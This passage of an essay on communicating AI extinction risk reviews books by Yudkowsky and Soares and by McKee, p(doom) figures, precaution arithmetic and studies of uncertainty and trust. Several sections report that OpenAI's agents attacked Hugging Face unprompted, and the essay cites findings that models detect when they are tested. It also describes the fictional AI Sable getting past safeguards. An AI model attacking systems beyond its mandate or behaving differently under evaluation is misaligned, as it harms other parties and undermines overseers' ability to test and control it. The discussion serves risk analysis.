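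He liked several things in it, including the comparison with evolution and the refrain that companies grow AI systems rather than build them. The refrain explains in a few words why the companies understand so little about their own systems.

McKee's main complaint was that the chapters ended just as they were getting started. Yudkowsky and Soares's audiobook lasts a little over six hours, while his own lasts more than ten. They write that it might help if more people knew how frightened the experts are, but they describe that fear only briefly, and McKee wanted pages of quotations and examples. They put much of the supporting material on a website, with a code to scan at the end of each chapter. McKee doubted that many readers would scan it, and people listening to the audiobook on a walk are even less likely to.

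He wanted the book to be at least 20 percent longer. When somebody suggested that the book would lose 20 percent of its readers as a result, he strongly disagreed, and said a test would be nice but impossible. A publisher could run one, though it would be expensive, by sending a long version and a short version to randomly chosen people and seeing how many finished each and what they could explain afterwards.

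McKee also thought the book was written for people who enjoy science. It uses evolution to explain AI, but most people don't really know how evolution works, and he found the passage on sexual selection too short for readers new to the idea. He preferred the true story of leaded petrol to the alien parables, and wanted the extinction scenario to start from real events.

The policy chapters baffled McKee most. Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips without international monitoring, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands. McKee found this almost laughable but was ready to hear how it might work. He wanted to know how governments and corporations would react, and how a politician who proposed something so damaging to the economy would stay in office, but the book didn't explain either.

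One critic who says Yudkowsky and Soares leave out too much explanation has a competing book, which gives him an obvious reason to find fault. Reviewers without one make the same criticism, but they are divided on whether ordinary readers can follow the argument.

### Reviewers inside and outside the field

Alexander, in his review for Astral Codex Ten, said he would be comfortable recommending the book to ordinary people. *Book Review*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, is much harsher about the writing. The reviewer agrees that companies must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe, and thinks the book outlines the core argument well enough. But he calls it "a chore to read", with smug prose and tortured sentences, and resents its five pages on nuclear reactors when AI terms go unexplained. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticizes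 the writing more gently; its reviewer wished that two people so desperate to warn the public had hired a better editor.

In her review *More Was Possible*, Collier takes superintelligence seriously but finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. She advises newcomers to read the posts, but few will, because the posts are nearly 20 years old and enormously long.

The reviewers from outside the field split as well. Lawson (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote for British family doctors, whose journal he edits. The book's message seemed so melodramatic that he almost blushed to write it down, yet he found the case "grimly persuasive". He explained that nobody knows how to solve alignment, that we get only one attempt, and that we can't use a good AI to police the others because we would first have to align that one. Lawson plainly followed the argument, but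 he works with science every day, so he isn't the reader McKee was worried about.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) reviewed the book harshly. The reviewer said its parables had "the verve and depth of a school play about road safety", and he thought the proposed treaty might well start a nuclear war that would kill us before AI could. A month earlier, the magazine had published an article by Paul Wood that called the book important and urged readers to consider its arguments. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker found the book condescending and shallow but accepted that its authors are earnest.

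Some critics enjoyed the book without being persuaded by it. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it extremely readable but thought its argument was fatally flawed. Ian Leslie, in The Observer, had a lot of fun with it but remained unconvinced that superintelligence is imminent. Transformer's reviewer disliked nearly every page but agreed with much of the conclusion. Better prose might therefore have led more people to finish the book, but it wouldn't necessarily have persuaded them.

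Outsiders' reactions deserve more weight here than insiders' predictions. McKee observed that most of the reviewers he had read, like him, already cared about AI risk and were guessing how other people would take the book. Collier says she can't guess. One Goodreads reader also guessed, expecting the book to backfire and make AI safety researchers look like unscientific eccentrics.

### Complaints that a better editor could not fix

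Better editing could have dealt with many of the complaints, including those about the sentences, the reactors and the aliens. The complaint about air strikes is also partly about presentation. Alexander and Transformer's reviewer both point out that arms-control agreements are already backed by force. Alexander would have said only that the treaty follows usual arms-control practice, to give hostile critics less to quote. But rewording would not answer McKee's question about whether governments would ever agree to such a treaty.

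Complaints about missing explanations are harder to classify. Transformer's reviewer asks why a superintelligence would exterminate us when people are far more powerful than monkeys and still keep them around. A defender of the book replied under the review that its website answers the same question about horses. He added that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of clearing land. So an answer existed, but readers of the printed book didn't get it. The point about primates is a good answer to anyone who expects a powerful system to leave us in peace, but it doesn't support the title's claim that *everyone* dies, because endangered monkeys are still alive.

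Collier objects mainly to the argument itself, which in MIRI's traditional version depends on a "fast takeoff", in which recursive self-improvement suddenly produces a single system far more capable than all of humanity. Engineers then can't practise on anything similar beforehand, and they get one attempt at aligning a system that can kill them. If AI improves gradually, they can learn something from each generation about the next, and may catch dangerous behaviour while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

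Collier complains that fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction and no defence, although the claim about having only one attempt rests on it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, and she seems to be right about the question of certainty. Gradual progress could still end in disaster if companies ignored what they learned along the way, but the outcome would then depend on how people behaved, so nobody could call it nearly certain on technical grounds alone.

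She also noticed something odd about the refrain that McKee liked. The book uses the fact that companies grow AI systems as a reason to expect alien values, but in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand, and he expected alien values then too. Reaching the same conclusion from two starting points is not illogical, but readers should know that learning how companies really make these systems did not change his mind.

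In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares compare safety tests on weaker systems to testing a Mars probe on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why there should be such a sharp divide between a system weak enough to study and one strong enough to kill everyone. He also notes that people could strengthen in advance every obstacle that Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, gets past. For instance, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful model writes.

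He also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague follows. Later events partly support him, because people did notice the Hugging Face attack, but it is unclear whether they will do enough about it. A longer book could have said more about all three questions, but its authors could not have obtained the missing evidence.

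Alexander doubts that more argument about alignment would help much. He thinks people tend to ignore speculative disasters. If a claim isn't obviously true and would change everything, they decide it must be false because changing everything would be inconvenient. This habit is sometimes useful. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted catastrophe never came. But the same habit left the United States unprepared for COVID-19 in early 2020. Alexander suggests that a convincing book would explain why AI deserves to be an exception. That explanation would be useful to lawmakers, who hear warnings of catastrophe most weeks and can't act on them all.

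### A sceptical bestseller's rival

Readers who distrust the whole subject can now choose a popular book that agrees with them, Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life after AI* (2026). Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching website at the University of Texas, recommends it as an entertaining and accessible introduction to the ethical and economic issues, so it competes with McKee's book for the same beginners.

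ICWA's *Who serves whom?* summarises Doctorow's argument that AI companies can justify their valuations only if investors believe the technology will transform the economy. He says warnings of apocalypse help these companies, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The review gives Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a prime example of such warnings. Doctorow predicts that more chips and data will not produce a superintelligence, any more than a horse will "foal a locomotive".

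This accusation fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly if it is about motives, because they want to shut down the research that the companies are selling. It is stronger as a claim about effects, and AI safety's history supports it, since some people who heard that superintelligence would be enormously powerful wanted to build it. Transformer's reviewer recalls that Greg Brockman read Yudkowsky avidly before co-founding OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major backer. Sam Altman once said that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to accelerate the technology.

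None of this shows whether the warning is true. The locomotive line is also an analogy and has the usual weakness, since where AI research leads is unknown in a way that the offspring of horses is not. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a reply from someone who takes the risk seriously, objects to Doctorow's appeal to consciousness for the same reason McKee does, that a system can do harm without being conscious. The reply adds that Doctorow should see this because he has written so much about the harm corporations do.

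Robert Wright's *The God Test* takes AI's power much more seriously. According to The New Republic, Wright presents advanced AI as a possible next stage of evolution, perhaps the last, and as both an opportunity and a threat.

### Sales, giveaways and changed minds

The 2025 book reached far more people than McKee's. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a forum post titled with the book's initials, reported that it ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic non-fiction and eighth on the hardcover list. MIRI says interviews with the authors have had millions of views. *MIRI Newsletter 125* announced Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions, with a Dutch one to follow in March 2026. McKee attributes his smaller readership to having no famous name, existing following or institution behind him.

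A place on a bestseller list partly reflects how well a book's supporters are organised. MIRI asked supporters to order early and rewarded them with two online events, one of them a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban. McKee reckons that a committed community can account for 6,000 to 8,000 sales by itself, for instance by paying for book groups. One commenter on the forum post wondered what the list measured, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. Another replied that bookshops pay attention to the list. If so, supporters who buy early may help the book reach people outside their community.

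Giveaways have a similar difficulty. The admirer who gave away *Uncontrollable* later worked with Impact Books, a group that posted free copies to people who asked, and he also offered to fund local groups. An organiser in Australia asked McKee about a bulk discount for the same purpose. Readers don't have to pay for these copies, but the people who request a free book on AI risk are mostly curious or worried already. The number of copies sent also doesn't show how many recipients opened the book or passed it on.

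Few people will read any of these books. If 50,000 American adults read one, that is about one in 5,000. Alexander therefore mentions the view that a book is "a ritual object" that sets off a burst of publicity and leaves a paragraph or so in the public's memory. A title that is a complete sentence suits this purpose because a journalist can't name the book without stating its claim, which isn't true of "Uncontrollable". On this view, the interviews matter more than the chapters, so McKee's complaints about missing detail matter less. But publicity doesn't help an aide or sceptic who opens the book to find out whether the title's claim is true.

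MIRI said in late 2025 that it was still early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It reported that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the issue, and that some members of Congress, whom it did not name, said the book had influenced their thinking. Politeness to an author's colleagues could explain some of these responses, and news coverage of AI could explain some of the awareness. When a prospective donor asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded, an employee, speaking for himself, answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk". MIRI was planning to recruit someone to measure which arguments work. It also reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, so accusing its authors of writing it for the money would be unfair.

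The most precise record of a changed mind comes from a reader of *Uncontrollable*. Bayesian Investor reported that after the book prompted him to reconsider alignment in light of recent evidence, he unexpectedly lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from 15% to 12%. He already knew nearly everything in the book, so his case is weak evidence of how beginners would respond. He would still count as a success in sales figures, or in a survey that asked only whether the book had made him think, even though his estimate of the risk fell.

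Campaigners could find out more about a book's effect at little cost. When more people ask for a free copy than there are copies, they could draw lots, then ask winners and losers the same questions six months later. Both groups would have wanted the book, which avoids the problem with comparing readers and non-readers, who may already have differed in their views.

### How quickly the books date

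Bostrom wrote before most AI research used deep learning, the method behind today's AI. AISafety.info warns that he therefore doesn't discuss large language models, the systems behind chatbots. His general argument about goals and control has lasted better because it doesn't depend on any particular method.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects most books on AI to contain something discredited within 14 months, but he found only one doubtful case in *Uncontrollable* when the book was that old. McKee explains misalignment through Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, and asks whether a machine that obeyed them could perform surgery, since surgeons cut people open. The blogger thought that by January 2025 chatbots had enough common sense to answer this wisely. A newcomer who tried the question on a chatbot might conclude that engineers had solved alignment,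 but a wise answer would show only that the chatbot understood the rule, not that it would follow it.

Alexander complained that in the 2025 book's scenario, the AI Sable's sudden leap in ability depends on an invented technique that makes a system much smarter by running it on many chips at once. Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which came out after Yudkowsky and Soares had written the story, already did something similar.

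Reviews also go out of date. In December 2025 Kraus could still argue that the ancestors of any superintelligence had so far been mostly "comparatively harmless chat assistants", but seven months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who gives a friend either book today should probably mention the attack too.

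## Saying how uncertain the risk is

A communicator who prefers Darren McKee's measured message to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty still has to decide which kind of uncertainty to admit. People use "uncertain" to describe a probability, disagreement among experts, or ignorance of what could happen.

On Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg imagined a village beside a lake that has never overflowed in living memory. The villagers have never considered that it might flood, so they can't ask how likely a flood is. They would be better off if a hydrologist told them the lake had a 2% chance of flooding each year, or even if two hydrologists disagreed, one saying 1% and the other 10%.

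A book or briefing might state a probability, such as "there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement in which some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. McKee conveys ignorance with the example of Wi-Fi signals, which can show where people are in a room. Nobody knew this until somebody worked it out, and he asks what a more insightful system might work out next.

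Listeners easily mistake one kind of uncertainty for another. A speaker who puts the risk "somewhere between 5% and 30%" may mean that she can't narrow down her own estimate, or that her colleagues' estimates vary that widely. "We don't know" is worse, since one listener may hear it as "about 50%" and another as "the experts looked and found nothing".

### The p(doom) figure

People who follow AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", a term based on the mathematical notation for probability. London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?*, a podcast episode with McKee, defines it as the likelihood that superintelligence will be catastrophic for humanity. A single number is easy to remember and compare, and it shows when someone has changed their mind, as when the blogger who read McKee's book went from 15% to 12%.

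A p(doom) figure can be unclear about whether it assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds one by 2060, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her p(doom) is 30% by the podcast's definition, but the chance of a catastrophe from a superintelligence built by 2060 is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. She could honestly give a journalist either figure. "Doom" is also vague. It may mean extinction, or it may include a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

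McKee complained to Greenberg that the media want a snippet, such as a 10%, 90% or 0% chance of extinction. Given more time, someone who offers such a number would probably admit to being unsure about a good deal and describe several plausible outcomes. A number quoted without its definition or date can make two people who largely agree look like opponents.

McKee's comparison with a weather forecast reminds listeners that they take an umbrella without being sure of rain. It also makes p(doom) look better founded than it is. Anyone can check whether it rained on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way. McKee himself contrasts AI with car and home insurance, where companies project from past claims. For AI he draws on surveys of experts, the views of prominent researchers on both sides and the predictions on forecasting websites,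 and he calls none of them definitive. A speaker who borrows his comparison should therefore say where her number comes from, even if it is her own guess.

### From uncertainty to precaution

Greenberg pointed out that people draw opposite conclusions from "we don't really know". Some conclude that anyone who calls AI very risky is overclaiming and has no credibility. Others conclude that we must take precautions. McKee is in the second group, and he likes to ask whether people would rather be over-prepared or underprepared. Spelled out, his reasoning needs several premises:

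1. The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The loss would be very large.
3. Some precaution available now would reduce the chance.
4. The precaution costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.
5. If we wait until we are certain of the danger, it will be too late to prepare.

If all of these are true, we should take the precaution now, although we don't know whether the catastrophe would ever have happened.

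The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution costs 0.5 units and halves the risk. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1 unit. The precaution saves half of that, which is exactly what it costs. If the risk is 20%, the expected loss is 20 units and the precaution saves 10, or 9.5 after its cost. If the risk is only 0.1%, it saves 0.05 units and is a waste of money. In general, the risk at which a precaution breaks even is

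cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed) = 0.5 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 1%.

The argument is useful because people can accept it without agreeing on p(doom). The precaution in the example is well worth taking at both ends of the 5% to 30% range that Scott Alexander gives for most of the field. It is worth taking even for a listener who mostly sides with the sceptics. If she gives 90% weight to an estimate of 0.1% and 10% weight to an estimate of 20%, her overall estimate is about 2.1%, still above the break-even point.

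AI companies have already acted in roughly this way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. The precaution was modest, and the companies didn't have to show that anyone would use a model for this purpose before taking it.

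### Testing the premises

In the example, the conclusion depends on whether the risk is above or below 1%, so it matters who makes the estimate. Most people who publish such estimates chose to study AI risk, and someone who thought the danger negligible would probably have chosen another subject. Their estimates may therefore be too high. People who build AI for a living have a reason to give low ones, though some of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If nobody can list what might happen, a sceptic can fairly say that 0.1% is no more of a guess than 10%.

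McKee proposes that AI companies write down, before training a model, what they expect it to be able to do. This avoids having to trust either side's guess. A company whose predictions are mostly right has earned some trust, but one whose predictions are badly wrong doesn't understand what it is building, and McKee would give it less freedom to continue. Checking the predictions wouldn't produce a p(doom), but it would give some measure of how well companies understand their models.

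The precaution may also fail. Greenberg doubted that the usual proposals, such as transparency rules and tests before release, would prevent a dangerous system or even give warning of one. A system's abilities might jump so suddenly that tests that worked on its predecessors would fail. McKee answered that countries have cooperated before, with mixed success, on landmines, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons, and that cooperation would be worth trying even with a 10% chance of success.

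That depends on the risk. Suppose the precaution in the example has a 10% chance of halving the risk and otherwise does nothing. On average it removes 5% of the risk, so it breaks even at a risk of 10% instead of 1%. McKee is then right if the risk is 20% and wrong if it is 5%. The cost matters just as much. A precaution that cost ten times as much would also need ten times the risk to justify it, and a ban on advanced AI would cost far more than a safety test. Some precautions could increase the danger, for example by holding back careful developers while careless ones overtake them, and no estimate of the risk would justify those.

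Perhaps the most serious worry is that the same reasoning would justify almost anything. If the loss were a million units instead of 100, the precaution would be worth taking at a risk of one in a million. Human extinction can seem worse than any number of units, so an advocate could defend any expense by pointing to a chance too small for anyone to check. An opponent could imagine a plague that only advanced AI could stop and conclude, by the same reasoning, that we must not slow down at all.

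An advocate can avoid this by offering some evidence that the danger is real, rather than only pointing out that nobody has ruled it out. The case for the companies' safeguards against biological weapons meets this standard, since AI systems can already provide expert-level laboratory instructions. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for the danger of loss of control. The advocate should also compare precautions with each other, because a government that pays for one has less to spend on the next. Stated this carefully, the argument supports cheap measures much more strongly than drastic ones, which may be why McKee, who relies on it, asks for labels and liability rules.

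### Hedging and false confidence

Hearing about all these uncertainties may leave a listener with nothing definite. If an expert tells a lawmaker that AI might or might not kill everyone, and that other experts disagree, the lawmaker has no clear claim to repeat and a good excuse to move on to something else. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) cites earlier research suggesting that uncertainty can give people a reason to carry on as they are. Nate Soares argues for bluntness partly because of this worry.

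The usual reply is that false confidence does more damage in the end, because people stop trusting a forecaster whose forecast fails. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles warned that the media report very uncertain estimates as absolutes, and that people may resent this if they feel misled. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating the Value and Values of Science* adds that when communicators play down the limits of their data, the public finds it harder to understand that knowledge can change. That understanding matters more for AI than for most subjects, because AI research changes every few months.

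Forecasts with dates are the easiest to rebut. A campaigner who announces that AI will take over the internet within a year will look foolish if it doesn't. Dario Amodei said only that it *might* be able to, so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened. But a sceptic can object that a forecast containing "might" can never be proved wrong. Giving a probability and a date answers this objection, because others can score the record of someone who makes many such forecasts.

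The reply does little to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. The forecast applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, so uneventful years before then can't refute it.

A speaker who is unsure about the danger can still make a clear request that a lawmaker could repeat, such as "I don't know whether this model is dangerous, so I want someone independent to test it before its release." Legislative staff may care more about whether a speaker knows the subject than about how confident the speaker sounds.

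### Uncertainty as a ground for hope

McKee doesn't want people to feel that the situation is hopeless, and he told Greenberg that "uncertainty cuts both ways". Many problems in AI safety are still unsolved, but they may be solvable, and people are more likely to find solutions if they look for them.

The admirer who gave away copies of *Uncontrollable* found its ending a bit disappointing. He summed up McKee's reasons for hope as that we are uncertain and that despair doesn't help. He blamed the situation more than McKee.

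He has a point. McKee is consistent, since a 20% risk of catastrophe is also an 80% chance of avoiding one. But being uncertain only means that success is possible, and someone who puts the risk at 95% is uncertain too. Telling people that despair is counterproductive gives them a reason to keep working but doesn't show that the work is likely to succeed. In the worked example, a hopeful reader would want to know how much of the risk the precaution removes. A chapter about a safety technique that had worked, or a treaty that countries had kept, would give her some idea.

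### Experiments on uncertainty and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested communicators' common assumption that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower".

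On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence reduced trust by a statistically significant amount. It also lowered trust in the report's writers from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range did not change it.

Later experiments varied the wording and the topic. Doubling the width of the range made no clear difference, perhaps because few people know what a wide range for unemployment looks like. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers didn't seem to take it as a sign of uncertainty. In an experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

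The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. One version of the article gave the rate as 3.9%, and another gave it as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of the second version thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

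Across the four online experiments combined, giving a range lowered trust in the number by an effect size of 0.15 and had practically no effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. None of the experiments showed a significant increase in trust from admitting uncertainty.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary for unemployment, but the unemployed could in principle be counted, unlike future catastrophes. The researchers note that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

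For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries in the spring of 2020 that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the people who produced it. In a second experiment, 2,309 people in the United Kingdom read about either current or predicted deaths, and a range again made little difference to trust in either case. Saying only that the figures were uncertain, without giving a range, could lower trust in both the numbers and their source.

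Some evidence conflicts with these results. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study, in which people who saw predicted deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

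Research on sea level is closer to how people talk about AI because it deals with worst cases. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of Americans predictions that included either the worst case alone or both the best and worst cases. Including both made people more accepting of the message and more trusting of the scientists, but including only the worst case did not.

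Half the participants then read another sentence, quoted in Stanford News (2019): "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* (Howe et al.) reports that this sentence undermined the benefit of giving the best and worst cases. People who warn about AI often admit ignorance in a similar way, describing only the worst case and then adding that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would bring it about. The sea-level results suggest describing a good outcome as well, and being careful about ending on the unpredictable part.

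Telling people that experts disagree seems to do more harm than other ways of expressing uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants. Messages that portrayed scientists or their findings as in conflict never had a positive effect on belief or credibility, and they accounted for most of the negative effects. For example, people who read contradictory findings in health news thought the research less credible and were less inclined to behave healthily. Messages that gave probabilities or error ranges had positive effects or none.

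Stating uncertainty usually does little harm. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found an effect size of −0.12 for disagreement. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09. This seems to contradict the results for the vague sentence about unemployment, possibly because people learn what is missing from "we have not yet tested this", while "it could be higher or lower" only gives them a reason to doubt the number they have just read. Gustafson and Rice mention focus groups in which people readily accepted that information was the best currently available and might change.

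Hiding the disagreement among AI researchers won't solve this problem, because a listener will soon meet a researcher who mentions it. Quoting only worried researchers would also be dishonest. A communicator can instead explain what the disagreement is about. "They disagree about whether companies will learn to control these systems in time, and nobody has shown that they will" gives a listener more to think about than "experts are divided". Nobody in these studies read about human extinction, though, so we can only guess how people would react to a p(doom) with a range around it.

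### How the International AI Safety Report words it

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction, chaired the report. It makes no policy recommendations.

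The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) centres on an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work or even do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. This is similar to the precaution argument, but the report gives the risks of acting as much space as the risks of waiting and doesn't say which are greater. That will disappoint officials who want to be told what to do, but it makes the report harder for opponents of regulation to dismiss as campaigning.

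The summary says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. It gives a reason for each possibility. For example, a shortage of data or energy might slow progress, and AI systems that help with AI research might speed it up. Officials can watch for these developments, so the summary is more useful to them than if it said only that the future is uncertain.

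The word "plausible" is still a weakness because it could mean 5% or 60%. Van der Bles and her colleagues note that people differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". Bengio writes in his foreword that the new edition includes more specific scenarios and forecasts, from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes. The scenarios run from stagnation to faster improvement, and they at least describe what officials might have to deal with, even where nobody can say how likely it is.

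The report also says how strong its evidence is. There is now robust evidence for some risks, it says, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that depend on future AI abilities, researchers have only modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A lawmaker who reads this will know that some of the report's claims are better established than others, and will have an answer ready when an opponent says the worst scenarios are speculative.

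On loss of control, the summary says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. It also says that models have become more likely to tell when someone is testing them, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. The first claim is surprisingly definite for such a cautious document, and the second gives a reason to doubt it. Five months later, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That doesn't quite refute the report, because the attack ended with little damage and the report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. But the attack would have badly surprised an official who remembered only "current systems lack the capabilities". The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so anyone who quotes that sentence in a briefing should include the date.

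## When a frightening message helps and when it backfires

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers without anyone asking them to. That fact is alarming even when a speaker reports it calmly. Calling it terrifying, or describing it in a shaking voice, adds an alarmed tone. Saying that AI has declared war on humanity is alarmism, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. A calm speaker can also be alarmist, for example by saying "Superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and kill everyone" without good evidence for the date.

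Critics tend to use "alarmist" for alarming facts, alarming tone and overstated claims alike, which makes them hard to answer. Darren McKee could defend the cover of *Uncontrollable* by pointing to the alarming fact that people who build AI think it might cause extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares can't defend the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that way, because it claims certainty. Whether it claims too much depends on whether their argument is sound, so two people who agree about tone could still disagree about whether the book is alarmist because they disagree about alignment.

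### Soares's case for bluntness

Soares thinks that most people who fear extinction are too timid about saying so, especially in Washington. He argued this in the summer of 2025, shortly before his book came out, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, gives further reasons. Put together, his argument has these premises:

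1. Listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. If she treats her worry as shameful, so will they.
2. A speaker who hides her main worry behind a lesser one, such as deepfakes, gives arguments that don't quite make sense, and listeners notice.
3. Officials are readier to hear about extinction than advocates think.
4. Measures against the lesser problems won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
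5. There may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

Anyone who fears extinction should therefore say so plainly.

Soares explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant can cause a backlash. A speaker can therefore follow his advice while speaking quietly, and while holding a lower estimate of the risk than his own. In the online discussion of his post, he proposed a test of whether the speaker has named the key issue as she sees it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% passes if she says so and adds that nobody should be running such a risk. A speaker fails if she is very worried about superintelligence but tells a lawmaker only that terrorists might misuse chatbots.

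The premise about embarrassment is plausible, though it fits the footnote badly because embarrassment is a matter of manner. Most people have seen a salesman lose a sale by seeming nervous. But Soares offers no measurements, and one of his remedies looks risky. He suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. The question may give pause to someone who has never considered the subject, but it won't work on a listener who knows that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, dismisses the danger.

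One AI safety researcher replied that treating a belief as obvious is usually a mistake when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they feel less free to voice doubts. He recommended stating the worry plainly while making clear which parts are likely to be new or contentious. Soares largely agreed and said that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

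The premise about evasion is stronger, but it applies only to speakers who are hiding something. If a campaigner believes that everyone is about to die and asks for an annual report, a lawmaker may well wonder what she really wants. People who sincerely worry most about bioterrorism are not being evasive when they talk about it, and more Americans fear human misuse of AI than fear autonomous agents.

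Some experience from campaigning supports Soares. An organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI had hoped to recruit people through their other complaints about AI and persuade them to worry about extinction later. A Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The organiser now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does. But one failed recruitment drive is weak evidence, and PauseAI did not try a blunt appeal about extinction on the same people.

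Soares supports the claim about officials with a story about a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he had a much bigger worry, which was that recursive self-improvement could lead to a superintelligence that wiped people out, starting in as little as three years.

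The other guests had plainly misjudged the official. But an official who accepts a dinner with people worried about AI isn't typical. Acquaintances have also warned Soares that politicians may be telling supporters what they want to hear. He concedes that none of the members of Congress who privately praised his book would yet endorse it publicly, although some lawmakers elsewhere have signed a statement that mentions extinction.

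### The endorsements

Soares's best evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time, which he admits may have been a polite refusal. He had expected much less from people in that profession.

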